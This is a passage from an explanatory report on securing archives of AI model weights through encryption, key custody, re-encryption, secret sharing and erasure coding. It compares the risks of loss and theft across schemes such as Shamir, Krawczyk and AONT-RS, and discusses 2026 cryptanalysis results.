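They also mention two lesser dangers. Future archivists might not know how to decrypt the file, which is unlikely if the archive uses a well-known standard cipher. One damaged spot might also make a whole encrypted document unreadable. Whether it does depends on how the archive applies the cipher. In counter mode, a common method, an error in the ciphertext damages only the same bits of the decrypted file. With any method, the archive can repair the ciphertext from another replica.

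Keeping several copies of the key protects against loss. Four people can each keep a copy on a card in a safe, and they can check their copies without showing them to anyone. The archive sends all four the same random block of data, and each holder encrypts it on a disconnected device and reports the result. If three results match and one doesn't, the fourth holder has a damaged key or made a mistake. The results don't reveal the key as long as the cipher is secure, and the check takes seconds, whereas hashing the weights takes three hours. Replacing a lost or damaged key is riskier, because someone has to carry a good copy to its holder.

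The answer is incomplete against theft, because Altman and Landau did not model stolen keys, and their four copies give a thief four targets. At the invented rate, the chance that at least one key leaks is 3.9% per decade, compared with 1% for a single copy. A key is also easier to steal than a model. Copying two terabytes takes hours, but a visitor can photograph a card in a second. Under the limit RAND suggests on outgoing data, a thief would need 20 years to send out the weights but only about a hundredth of a second to send out the key. An audit wouldn't reveal the theft, because the original card would still be in the safe.

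An archive can reduce the risk of a key leaking by keeping each key inside a device that answers the monthly challenge but never displays the key, or by splitting the key into shares so that no one holder has all of it. The LOCKSS designers were too pessimistic about copying and auditing keys, but they were right that secrets leak. A leaked key does less immediate harm than leaked weights, because the thief still needs the ciphertext.

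The risk grows over time, because a thief can take the ciphertext in one decade and the key in another. Over a century, at the same rates, there is a 50% chance that somebody steals at least one of seven ciphertexts and a 33% chance that somebody steals at least one of four keys. Assuming the same thief takes both, or two thieves trade, the chance that the weights are stolen is about 17%, half the risk of keeping four readable replicas.

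The archive can make theft much less likely by changing the key every ten years. It encrypts the weights under a new key, replaces every ciphertext, and destroys the old ciphertexts and all copies of the old key. A thief then has to get a ciphertext and its matching key within the same decade, which lowers the risk over a century to 2.6%. Before destroying anything, the archive must decrypt one of the new ciphertexts and check the hash of the result, because a mistake in changing the key could destroy the model.

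### Harvest now, decrypt later

Changing the key doesn't help if the cipher itself fails. In a *harvest now, decrypt later* attack, a thief takes ciphertext they can't read and stores it until somebody learns how to break the cipher. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a US National Security Agency (NSA) advisory of 2 December 2026, which warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose.

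Smith and colleagues object to re-encrypting an archive with a better cipher when the old one weakens, because it takes too long and does nothing about ciphertext that a thief already has. To estimate how long it takes, they divided the size of each of several large archives by its read speed. The last row of the table applies the same calculation to 100 terabytes of weights, or fifty two-terabyte models, at the Oak Ridge speed.

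| Archive | Size | Reading speed per day | Time to read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, US national laboratory | 80,000 TB | 400 TB | 6.75 months |
| ECMWF, European weather centre | 37,900 TB | 120 TB | 10.35 months |
| CERN, particle physics laboratory | 230,000 TB | 909 TB | 8.3 months |
| Fifty AI models | 100 TB | 400 TB | 6 hours |

These times cover only reading the data. Smith and colleagues estimate that writing the new ciphertext at least doubles them, and that leaving some capacity for normal work could double them again. With both doublings, the fifty models would take a day to re-encrypt. Oak Ridge would need more than two years, and its data would stay exposed until it was re-encrypted.

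A weight archive could manage without Oak Ridge's equipment. Reading 100 terabytes from one ordinary drive at a time, at 200 megabytes a second, would take about six days. Reading from fifty drives in parallel would take about three hours. Delivering the new ciphertexts to custodians in several countries would take longer than making them.

The objection about time therefore hardly applies to model weights, but the one about stolen copies applies in full, because re-encrypting the whole archive, even overnight, doesn't change a drive that a thief already has. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to switch algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness. That is sensible advice for protecting future messages, but in an archive it protects only the copies that haven't been stolen, so the first cipher used has to stay secure for as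 long as the weights are worth stealing.

Forged files are easier to guard against than loss of secrecy. If an archive signs its catalogue digitally and the signature method starts to look weak, it can sign the old signature again with a stronger method, but secrecy has no equivalent remedy. Smith and colleagues explain that re-signing works if the archive does it before the old signature fails.

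### What AI broke in 2026

AI systems weakened or broke several cryptographic schemes in 2026, but an archive uses different kinds of cryptography for different jobs.

| Kind | Job in an archive | What an attacker gains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric cipher, such as AES-256 | Hides the weights | Can read stolen ciphertext |
| Public-key encryption, such as RSA | Can send the key over a network | Can read a recorded message containing the key |
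| Digital signature, such as HAWK | Shows who issued a file or hash | Can pass off a false file as genuine |

HAWK was a candidate for a new signature standard that would resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack on HAWK in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in the lattice, a grid-like mathematical object, that HAWK depends on. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. A thief couldn't use the attack to decrypt anything, because HAWK signs messages rather than encrypting them, and AES doesn't use lattices.

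RSA encrypts messages with a public key that contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can find those primes can read the messages. Even without AI, researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number, in February 2020. RSA keys in use today are usually at least 2,048 bits long, because security standards treat 1,024 bits as too weak.

Comparing AES's 256-bit keys with RSA's 2,048-bit keys by length is misleading. An attacker can find an RSA key by factoring, which takes far less work than trying every possible key. An AES key is a random number with no public counterpart to factor, and nobody has published a practical shortcut of that kind for AES.

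The most serious news came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't say which cryptography was affected, but said that NIST's new post-quantum standards were not and that the public faced no immediate threat. Three days earlier, Valsorda (2026) had inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common form of public-key cryptography, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He thought RSA might be adequate, but only as a stopgap.

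The companies didn't mention AES, so their announcement doesn't show that it is secure. But their advice would be odd if they had broken it. They want everyone to adopt the post-quantum standards quickly, and the one for encryption, ML-KEM, only lets two computers agree on a key. The computers then use that key with a symmetric cipher, usually AES, to encrypt their messages, so switching to ML-KEM would achieve little if AES were broken.

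The December news still affects how an archive should deliver its key. If the archive sends the key over the internet under elliptic-curve encryption, someone may record the message, and anyone who later breaks that encryption can read the 32-byte key without having to attack AES. The archive can avoid this by having each holder collect the key in person, which is a small inconvenience with only four holders.

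### How safe AES-256 looks

Nobody can prove that AES is secure. Smith and colleagues point out that such a proof would also settle P versus NP, a major open problem in computer science. People trust AES because two decades of attacks have failed. An older American standard, DES, once had a similar reputation, but researchers later broke it.

The best public result from AI against AES so far is an attack on a weakened version. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten for AES-128 and fourteen for AES-256. In July, Anthropic published an attack on seven rounds of AES-128 that is 200 to 800 times as fast as the best earlier one. It still needs 2⁸⁹ operations and 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts, which are blocks that the attacker picks and gets the victim to encrypt under the secret key. A two-terabyte model contains only about 2³⁷ blocks, and someone who steals its ciphertext chose none of them. The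 attack therefore wouldn't help that thief even if the archive used the weakened cipher.

The cryptographer Matthew Green expects symmetric ciphers to withstand AI better than public-key schemes. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), he explains that a public-key scheme needs a neat mathematical structure that can be reversed with a secret. Researchers know only a handful of suitable structures, and too few people have studied them to rule out good attacks. Designers of symmetric ciphers instead try to leave no structure that an attacker could exploit.

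Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, agrees and adds that almost all known attacks on these ciphers rely on statistical patterns in how a change to the input affects the output. Researchers have already searched thoroughly for such patterns, so Aumasson thinks AI is unlikely to find an entirely new class of attack. That is the weakest part of the argument, because it predicts the limits of systems that are improving quickly. Aumasson also wrote in July that language models wouldn't break any established cryptographic scheme, which looks doubtful after the December announcement. The point about structure is stronger, and the evidence so far supports it. According to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026), Meta's researchers used AI to extend a statistical test to four rounds of another symmetric cipher, twice as many as before,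 and found no weakness in the full version.

Green hopes that AI will also help people design stronger ciphers if the present ones weaken. An archive could then encrypt its copies with the new ciphers, but this would not protect any encrypted copy that had already been stolen.

Quantum computers threaten AES much less than they threaten RSA. A large one could break RSA by factoring its public keys efficiently. Against a well-designed symmetric cipher, the best known general method is Grover's algorithm, which searches *N* possible keys in roughly √*N* steps. For AES-256, that reduces the search from 2²⁵⁶ keys to about 2¹²⁸ steps. At a billion steps a second, one machine would need about 10²² years. A million machines would be only a thousand times as fast, because the algorithm divides poorly among them.

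The longer key also provides a safety margin if someone finds a new attack on AES. The HAWK attack roughly halved that scheme's effective key strength. A comparable attack on AES-256 would leave 128 bits of security, which is still infeasible to break. On AES-128, it would leave 64 bits, which Aumasson considers breakable in practice. Since the longer key adds 16 bytes and a little computing time, an archive has no good reason to use the shorter one.

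For now, a stolen or badly delivered key is probably a greater danger than a failure of AES-256. Suppose the cipher has a 2% chance of failing within a century (another invented figure), and there is a 50% chance that someone steals at least one of the seven encrypted copies. The risk that someone reads the weights by breaking the cipher is then about 1%. If the archive publishes the ciphertext, that risk rises to 2%.

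### Using two ciphers

An archive can guard against the failure of one cipher by using two from the start. It encrypts the weights with AES-256 and then encrypts the result with a second cipher under an unrelated key. This is called a *cascade*, or layered encryption. To read the weights, an attacker has to break each cipher or steal its key. Smith and colleagues describe an archive design called ArchiveSafeLT that works this way.

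A carefully designed cascade can be as strong as its strongest cipher. If the archive uses the same key for both layers, an attacker who recovers it by breaking the weaker cipher can also remove the stronger one. The layers are easiest to combine safely if each cipher generates a stream of random-looking bits and adds them to the file. If the keys are also independent, the file is as hard to read as it would be under the stronger cipher alone, regardless of the order in which the ciphers are applied.

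The second layer of encryption adds a 32-byte key, some computing time and almost no disk space. If each cipher has an independent 2% chance of failing within a century, the chance that both fail is 0.04%.

But independent ciphers, like independent replicas, are hard to find. If Aumasson is right that nearly all attacks on symmetric ciphers belong to one family, an advance in that family could weaken several ciphers at once. Mythos Preview improved attacks on shortened versions of AES and two other block ciphers, LEA and Serpent, within months. Serpent would still be a reasonable second layer, because the practical attack reaches only 6 of its 32 rounds. ChaCha20 is another choice, since it mixes data by addition and rotation and has a very different design from AES.

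The archive can also add another layer of encryption to its replicas later, without taking the old key out of the safe. This is safer than decrypting everything, but somebody must keep an additional key for as long as the layer remains. Like re-encryption, a layer added later doesn't protect copies that were already stolen.

With two layers, an archive can also give the two keys to different groups. If four people hold copies of the first key and four others hold copies of the second, then with seven ciphertexts and the invented rates per decade, the chance of theft falls from 0.27% to about 0.01%. The chance of loss doubles to 0.02%, because losing every copy of either key would make the weights unreadable.

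## What is proved about erasure coding and secret sharing

In every arrangement so far, each custodian holds a complete readable replica, a complete ciphertext or a working key. An archive can instead split the data so that several custodians must combine their parts before anybody can read it. Mathematicians have proved how much secrecy some of these splits give and how much storage they need, whereas nobody has proved that AES is secure. But the proofs rest on assumptions about the custodians, which an archive has to judge for itself.

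### Erasure coding saves space

An *erasure code* turns *k* pieces of data into *n* fragments, any *k* of which are enough to rebuild the original. The smallest useful example is 2-of-3. The archive cuts a file into halves A and B, and adds them together to make a third fragment. Subtracting A from the sum gives B. Each fragment is half the size of the file, so the three take up 1.5 times its size, and the archive can lose any one of them and still rebuild the file. Two replicas also survive one loss but take up twice the size of the file.

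Each fragment is 1/*k* of the file, so storage grows by a factor of *n*/*k*. Splitting a two-terabyte model 3-of-5 gives five fragments of 667 gigabytes each, or 3.3 terabytes, and the archive survives the loss of any two. Three replicas also survive any two losses, but need six terabytes. The replicas are still safer, because three failures are more likely among five custodians than among three. If each custodian has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of loss is 0.86% for the fragments and 0.1% for the replicas.

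Codes with more fragments use polynomials. Krawczyk's *Secret Sharing Made Short* describes a simple code that works even with small numbers. If the data are 12, 5 and 3, they become the coefficients of 12 + 5*x* + 3*x*². The five fragments are the remainders when the polynomial's values at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are divided by 17.

| Custodian (*x*) | 12 + 5*x* + 3*x*² | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
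| 1 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 34 | 0 |
| 3 | 54 | 3 |
| 4 | 80 | 12 |
| 5 | 112 | 10 |

Each custodian gets one remainder. Keeping only the remainders stops the fragments from growing larger than the data. Finding three unknown coefficients takes three equations, so any three custodians can work out 12, 5 and 3, but two can't. The three equations always have exactly one solution because 17 is prime.

Erasure coding does not keep the data secret. In its common form, called *systematic*, *k* of the fragments are unaltered pieces of the original, like A and B above. This makes reading fast, because a reader who has those pieces only needs to join them. But if an archive splits a model 3-of-5 this way, three of the custodians each hold a third of the weights in readable form.

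In a non-systematic code like the one in the table, every fragment mixes all the pieces but still leaks information about them. Custodian 1 knows that the sum of the three numbers leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 17, which rules out 16 of every 17 possibilities. If the code treats every part of the file the same way, patterns that repeat in the file also repeat in the fragments. *AONT-RS*, a 2011 conference talk by Resch and Plank, illustrates this with a picture whose outline is still visible after encoding.

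### Shamir's secret sharing

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, wanted to protect encryption keys from both loss and theft. He began with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method requires each scientist to hold only one number.

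The method uses the same kind of polynomial as the erasure code, but only one of its coefficients is data. Suppose the secret is 12. The *dealer*, the person who splits the secret, picks two more numbers at random, say 5 and 3, and forms 12 + 5*x* + 3*x*². The five custodians receive 3, 0, 3, 12 and 10, the same values as before. The dealer then destroys the 5 and the 3.

Any three custodians can recover the secret by finding the curve through their three points and reading off its value at *x* = 0. For custodians 1, 2 and 3, this comes to

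3 × 3 − 3 × 0 + 3 = 12

The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which custodians take part, so they can be public. For custodians 2, 4 and 5, the multipliers are 9, 12 and 14. Their shares give 9 × 0 + 12 × 12 + 14 × 10 = 284, which also leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 17.

Suppose a thief has stolen the shares of custodians 1 and 2, which are 3 and 0. By the formula above, the secret equals 9 plus custodian 3's share. The thief doesn't know that share, and each possible value of it gives a different secret.

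| If custodian 3's share is | the polynomial is | and the secret is |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 + 6*x* + 14*x*² | 0 |
| 9 | 1 + 13*x* + 6*x*² | 1 |
| 3 | 12 + 5*x* + 3*x*² | 12 |
| 7 | 16 + 16*x* + 5*x*² | 16 |

Exactly one polynomial also fits the two stolen shares and each of the other thirteen possible secrets. Since the dealer chose the other coefficients at random, all 17 secrets are equally likely, and the thief knows no more about the secret than before the theft. A faster computer or a mathematical breakthrough would not help, even years after the theft, because the two shares contain no information about the secret. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security.

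To share a model, the dealer treats the weights as a long list of numbers and shares each one separately, with fresh random coefficients for each. A 3-of-5 split needs two random numbers for every number in the file, so a two-terabyte model needs four terabytes of random data. If the dealer generates this data from a short seed, secrecy depends on the generator, much as encryption depends on the cipher. Krawczyk points out that most implementations of perfect schemes provide only computational security, for this reason or because the dealer encrypts the shares for delivery.

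Publishing a hash of the weights also breaks perfect secrecy, because someone with unlimited computing power could use it to check guesses. Smith and colleagues describe an archive design that replaced its hashes with a special kind of cryptographic commitment to avoid this. The leak is tiny for a large model, since a 32-byte hash reveals at most 256 bits of information about a 16-trillion-bit file.

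### Why each share must be as large as the secret

Shamir's shares need far more storage than erasure-coded fragments. The polynomial 12 + 5*x* + 3*x*² encodes three data numbers in an erasure code but only one in Shamir's scheme, and both store five values. Splitting a two-terabyte model among five custodians with Shamir's scheme therefore takes ten terabytes, as much as five full replicas, whatever the threshold.

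Karnin, Greene and Hellman proved in *On Secret Sharing Systems* (1983) that if too few shares reveal nothing about the secret, each share must be at least as large as the secret. In a 3-of-5 scheme, two shares reveal nothing and any three reveal the whole secret. The third share must therefore supply as much information as the secret contains, so it can't be smaller than the secret. Any of the five shares could be the third, so the same limit applies to all of them.

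*The Size of a Share Must Be Large* (Csirmaz, 1997) proves that if unauthorized groups must learn nothing about the secret, each share must be at least as large as the secret. The proof covers any rule about who may open the secret, as long as each custodian is needed in at least one group that can open it. Some rules require larger shares than a threshold does. Suppose an archive has four custodians and can be opened only by A and B together, by A and C together, by B, C and D together, or by any larger group that includes one of these. Then A or B must hold a share at least 1.5 times the size of the secret, or three terabytes for a two-terabyte model. An archive that trusts some custodians more than others can avoid such rules by using an ordinary threshold and giving the trusted custodians extra shares, as Shamir suggested for company presidents.

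Smith and colleagues consider secret sharing impractical for very large archives because of the storage it requires. This is a problem for an archive of many exabytes (millions of terabytes), but not for a few dozen models, because storing two terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year. The cost of storing shares of a 32-byte key is negligible.

### Choosing the threshold

As before, let *p* be a custodian's chance of losing their share and *q* the chance of a thief getting it, with every event independent. The archive loses the secret if more than *n* − *k* shares fail, and a thief gets it by stealing at least *k*. If C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* custodians out of *n*, then

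chance of loss = sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* from *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*

chance of theft = sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *q*ⁱ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* from *k* to *n*

Take the same invented figures as before, 0.1 for *p* and 0.01 for *q* per decade. In a 3-of-5 scheme, three, four or five shares must fail to cause a loss, so the chance is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 = 0.0086 (rounded)

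The same calculation with 0.01 gives a chance of theft of about 0.00001. The table compares other thresholds.

| Threshold | Chance of loss | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 (readable replicas) | 0.00001 | 0.049 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.00046 | 0.00098 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0086 | 0.00001 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.081 | 0.00000005 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.41 | 0.0000000001 |
| 3-of-7 | 0.00018 | 0.00003 |

Lowering the threshold from three to two makes loss about 19 times less likely and theft about 100 times more likely. Because theft was very unlikely to begin with, its chance rises by only 0.1 percentage points, while the chance of loss falls by 0.81. On these figures, 2-of-5 is better than 3-of-5 unless theft is more than about eight times as bad as loss. Raising the threshold from three to four makes sense only if theft is more than 7,000 times as bad.

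The 3-of-7 scheme in the last row has a lower chance of both loss and theft than 2-of-5. An archive can reduce both risks by raising the threshold as it adds custodians, an option that readable replicas don't offer. But it then has two more organisations to vet, audit and replace when they fail.

Splitting only the key gives most of this benefit with little downside. With seven ciphertexts and four copies of the key, the earlier figures were 0.01% for loss and 0.27% for theft. If the archive instead splits the key 3-of-7 among seven people who hold no ciphertext, the chance of loss rises slightly to 0.018%, and the chance of theft falls to about 0.0002%, less than a thousandth of what it was.

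### Krawczyk's scheme

Krawczyk showed in 1993 how to combine the small fragments of an erasure code with the secrecy of a cipher. For a 3-of-5 split of a model, the scheme works as follows.

1. The dealer picks a random key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. An erasure code turns the ciphertext into five fragments, any three of which rebuild it.
3. Shamir's method turns the key into five shares, also with a threshold of three.
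4. Each custodian receives one fragment and one key share.

To recover the model, three custodians rebuild the ciphertext from their fragments and the key from their shares, then decrypt. Each custodian stores 667 gigabytes plus 32 bytes. The storage factor is *n*/*k*, or 1.67 here, compared with 5 for Shamir's method.

Krawczyk also proved that the scheme is as secure as its cipher. If a program could learn something about the weights from two custodians' data, an attacker could use it to break the cipher. The attacker would take any ciphertext, cut it into fragments, and add two random numbers in place of the key shares. The program would work just as well on this data, because two genuine shares of a key also look completely random.

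The proof doesn't help if the cipher fails, because a thief with one fragment could then read about a third of the weights. In *POTSHARDS*, a design for an archive without encryption, Storer, Greenan and colleagues (2007) object that splitting a ciphertext adds no protection once the cipher is broken. That is too strong for a large model, because a thief with two fragments could read at most two thirds of the data, while a thief with a full ciphertext replica could read all of it. It is hard to say what two thirds of a model would be worth, but a well-funded thief might be able to train a replacement for the rest.

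Later work has barely reduced the storage that Krawczyk's scheme needs. In *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing*, Aureliano, Cohen and D'Oliveira (2025) use parts of the ciphertext as the random coefficients for sharing the key, so each custodian stores a key share 1/*k* as long as the key instead of one of full length. They prove that no scheme of this type can do better, under reasonable assumptions about the cipher. When a 1,024-bit secret is split 2-of-3 with a 256-bit key, each share takes 1,024 bits with Shamir's method, 768 with Krawczyk's and 640 with theirs. For a two-terabyte model split 3-of-5 with the same key length, each custodian would store about 21 bytes less than with Krawczyk's scheme.

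### AONT-RS, which hides the key in the data

Krawczyk's scheme still requires sharing a key. In 2011, Resch and Plank published an alternative with no separate key to look after. It combines an *all-or-nothing transform*, which makes data unreadable to anyone who lacks any part of it, with Reed–Solomon coding, a standard family of erasure codes.

1. The dealer picks a random key, adds a known marker to the end of the weights, and encrypts both.
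2. The dealer hashes the entire ciphertext.
3. The dealer adds the hash to the key, attaches the result to the ciphertext, and discards the key.
4. A systematic erasure code splits this package into *n* fragments, any *k* of which rebuild it.

With small numbers, if the key is 9 and the hash is 6, the dealer attaches 15. Anyone who has the whole ciphertext can compute the 6 and subtract it to get 9, but someone missing part of it can't compute the hash and so can't recover the key. After decrypting, the reader checks the marker to see whether the data is intact.

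The storage factor is again *n*/*k*, apart from a few extra bytes. On the production hardware that Resch and Plank tested, the more secure of two versions wrote about 71 megabytes a second. At that speed, a two-terabyte model would take about eight hours to write, which hardly matters for a file that an archive writes once.

According to Smith and colleagues, if either the scheme's cipher or its hash fails, an attacker can recover readable data from a single fragment. As in Krawczyk's scheme, that fragment holds only part of the file. Chen, Laing and Martin (2016), in *Revisiting and Extending the AONT-RS scheme*, found two ways the original design leaks information about small files, but neither affects files of several terabytes. They repaired the design and proved the new version secure, though their proof treats the hash as a perfectly random function, which no real hash is.

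Before AONT-RS was formally published, Resch (2009), in a mailing-list post titled *cleversafe says*, quoted another objection to it. A reader, Russ Weeks, argued that the design reduces the security of AES-256 to that of the fragments, since anyone who controls *k* of them can read the data. That is true, and it is equally true of Krawczyk's scheme if the same custodians hold the fragments and the key shares. But an archive that uses Krawczyk's scheme can give the key shares to other people, which isn't possible with AONT-RS unless the archive encrypts the weights separately first.

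This difference also affects repairs. To replace a lost fragment, somebody has to bring *k* others together. With AONT-RS, that person can then read the model. With Krawczyk's scheme, they have only ciphertext, and the key shares can stay in their safes. With plain Shamir sharing, combining *k* shares reveals the weights unless the custodians use a special protocol for replacing shares. Krawczyk's scheme therefore looks better suited to a weight archive. AONT-RS saves each custodian from storing a 32-byte key share, but that hardly justifies giving whoever makes the repair access to the model each time.

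### Packed and ramp sharing

An archive can save some space without relying on a cipher if it accepts weaker secrecy. Karnin and colleagues described an early form of *packed* sharing, in which the dealer hides several numbers in one polynomial. The result is a *ramp* scheme, which has two thresholds. Custodians learn nothing up to the lower threshold and can recover everything at the upper one. In between, according to TU Berlin's *Ramp Secret Sharing*, they can learn an amount that grows steadily with each extra share.

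The polynomial 12 + 5*x* + 3*x*² can also hold two pieces of data, the 12 and the 5, with only the 3 random. One share reveals nothing about the pair, because the random number could be anything. A thief with two shares, 3 and 0, can't determine either number but can narrow the 289 possible pairs down to 17. Three shares reveal both numbers.

Each share is half the size of the data, because each polynomial encodes two numbers from the data. In general, the storage factor is *n* divided by the gap between the thresholds. With five custodians and thresholds of one and three, the factor is 2.5, so a two-terabyte model takes five terabytes instead of the ten that full-size shares would take.

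Krawczyk considered the security of ramp schemes questionable. It is easy to measure how much information has leaked, but not how useful it is to a thief or how hard it is to exploit. For example, most model weights are close to zero, so a thief who has reduced the possibilities to 17 pairs may be able to pick out the most plausible one. Two stolen shares could then reveal more than half of the model's content.

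The archive could prevent this by setting the thresholds at two and four, so that two shares reveal nothing. Each share would still be half the size of the model, but the archive would need four of its five custodians to recover it. With the invented figures, the chance of loss would rise from 0.86% to 8.1%. Disk space is cheap compared with the models, so full Shamir sharing seems a better choice than either version for an archive that distrusts ciphers.

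The table compares the schemes for a two-terabyte model with five custodians, any three of whom can recover it.

| Scheme | Storage factor | Total storage | What one stolen part reveals | What one stolen part reveals if the cipher fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure coding alone | 1.67 | 3.3 TB | Up to a third of the weights | Same; it uses no cipher |
| Shamir | 5 | 10 TB | Nothing | Nothing; it uses no cipher |
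| Krawczyk | 1.67 | 3.3 TB | Nothing useful | Up to a third of the weights |
| AONT-RS | 1.67 | 3.3 TB | Nothing useful | Up to a third of the weights |
| Ramp, thresholds 1 and 3 | 2.5 | 5 TB | Nothing | Nothing; it uses no cipher |

### What the proofs assume

Shamir's proof covers the shares but not the computer that makes them. Whoever splits the weights has a complete copy while doing so, and so does whoever reassembles them.

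The basic schemes also assume that custodians return the shares they received. If custodian 1 in the earlier example reports 4 instead of 3, the formula gives 15 instead of 12, with no sign of an error. An archive that has published a hash of the weights can detect the error by checking the result against the hash, and can then try other groups of three. Five custodians form only ten such groups, and if no more than two custodians are lying, at least one group is entirely honest.

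Krawczyk proposed a version that withstands false shares without trying every group, as long as most custodians are honest. In *Robust Computational Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals* (2006), Bellare and Rogaway found that it can fail if the cipher meets only Krawczyk's weak definition of security. Aureliano and colleagues credit them with proving the scheme secure in an idealised model of hash functions, and with an improved version that needs only standard assumptions. So an archive should check which version of a scheme a proof covers.

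A thief might also learn a little about every share without stealing a whole one. In the simplest 5-of-5 scheme, adding the five shares bit by bit gives the secret, so someone who learns only the last bit of each share can work out the last bit of the secret. Smith and colleagues note that Shamir's scheme is also vulnerable to leaks of this kind, and that nobody has yet tested the proposed remedies in an archive. The danger is smaller for drives kept unplugged in a vault.

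The most important assumption is that fewer than *k* custodians will ever work together against the archive. Storer and colleagues explicitly assume that a single archive may turn malicious but that a group is much less likely to. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any of the ten possible trios could recover the weights without telling the other two custodians. Even honest custodians' shares could be combined if three of them merged or a government ordered all three to hand over their shares. An archive with five custodians can limit this risk by placing at most two in any one country. No single government could then collect enough shares to read the model, and no disaster confined to one country could destroy it.

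The formula for theft also assumes that shares are stolen independently, but a thief who has one share has a reason to go after the rest. Storer and colleagues warn about insiders who know where the other shares are. Such insiders could steal exactly the shares they need, a few at a time over several years, and each intrusion might be too small to notice.

Even a small chance of a common cause can account for most of the risk of theft. Suppose one event, such as a flaw in software that every custodian uses, has a 0.1% chance per decade of exposing all five shares. The chance of theft in a 3-of-5 scheme is then about 0.1%, a hundred times the figure in the threshold table. Raising the threshold to four or five would hardly reduce the risk of theft, but would make loss much more likely.

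Thieves can also collect shares over several decades, just as they can collect ciphertexts and keys. If each custodian had a 1% chance of being robbed per decade, an invented rate, the chance of thieves getting at least three of the five shares within a century would be about 0.75%. If the custodians replaced their shares every ten years with new ones that can't be combined with the old, it would be about 0.01%.

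## Systems that have split archives among custodians

Engineers have built several archives that split data among custodians and measured how well they run. The custodians in these tests were mostly computers in one laboratory or data centres run by one company, so the tests showed more about the software than about human custodians. Better evidence about people comes from groups that share a key, such as the volunteers who help guard the root key of the internet's domain name system.

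### Splitting without encryption

Storer and colleagues designed POTSHARDS on the assumption that somebody will eventually break any cipher. Their software first splits each 750-kilobyte piece of a file into two *fragments*, and a reader needs both. It then uses Shamir's secret sharing to split each fragment into three *shards*, any two of which can rebuild the fragment. It spreads the six shards over independent archives so that no archive can read anything alone.

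The first split provides secrecy, and the second keeps the data readable while an archive is out of service. Together they store six bytes for every byte of data, or 12 terabytes for a two-terabyte model. With six custodians and the invented rates used earlier (10% for failure and 1% for theft), the chance of theft is about one in 11 million, but the chance of loss is 5.5% if nobody repairs anything. An ordinary 4-of-6 split also takes 12 terabytes. It lowers the chance of loss to 1.6% and raises the chance of theft only to about one in seven million, so a small archive gains little from splitting twice.

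POTSHARDS makes up for this with erasure coding across the archives, so that if one fails, the others can rebuild it. A replacement archive would normally collect blocks from all the surviving archives, which might give it enough shards to read some of the data. Storer and colleagues avoid this by having each surviving archive mask its block with a random number. Suppose, again keeping only remainders after division by 17, that the surviving blocks are 4, 7 and 11, and that the lost block was their sum, 5.

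1. The first archive adds a random 9 to its 4 and passes 13 to the second archive. It sends the 9 straight to the replacement.
2. The second adds its 7 and a random 2, and passes on 5. It sends the 2 to the replacement.
3. The third adds its 11 and a random 8, and sends the result, 7, to the replacement, followed by the 8.
4. The replacement subtracts 9, 2 and 8 from 7 and gets 5.

The replacement learns the lost block but none of the others. If it colludes with the second archive, though, the two can subtract 9 from 13 to get the first archive's 4. POTSHARDS changes the order of the archives between rounds, which makes such collusion less likely to succeed.

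To test the procedure, Storer and colleagues stored 25 megabytes of data across eight archives, made one archive fail, and rebuilt it. They did this three times, at 14.5 megabytes a second, and the rebuilt contents matched each time. Rebuilding two terabytes at that speed would take 38 hours. The test data was 80,000 times smaller than a two-terabyte model, so the experiment confirms that the method works but not that it would run for 38 hours without trouble.

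Storing and reading were slower. One user's computer could store 0.43 megabytes a second and read 0.50, while many computers working in parallel could together store 2.86 and read 4.66. At those speeds, a two-terabyte model would take 54 days to store from one computer and eight days from many. By 2009, Storer and colleagues reported 4 to 6 megabytes a second. They had written the prototype in Java and run it on Pentium 4 machines, so modern hardware should be much faster. Even without faster hardware, an archive that stores each model only once could accept a wait of eight days.

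POTSHARDS is also designed to make thieves conspicuous. Each shard contains an *approximate pointer*, which gives the region where the next shard lies but not its exact name. An owner who has lost the index can collect all of their own shards and work out which ones fit together. A thief with one shard has to request every name in the region, including many that belong to no shard, and the other archives would notice. This works better for a busy online archive than for a vault, because someone who copies whole drives from enough vaults gets every shard without making those requests, and can then fit them together as the owner would.

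### Dispersed storage as a product

Cleversafe, a Chicago company, developed AONT-RS in 2007 and sold it as part of its storage system. One early customer was the Museum of Broadcast Communications, which had 100,000 hours of old radio and television. According to Resch and Plank, the museum's system cut the data into 16 slices, any 10 of which could rebuild it, and spread them over eight American sites on three power grids. The system used 64 terabytes of disk to store 40 terabytes of data.

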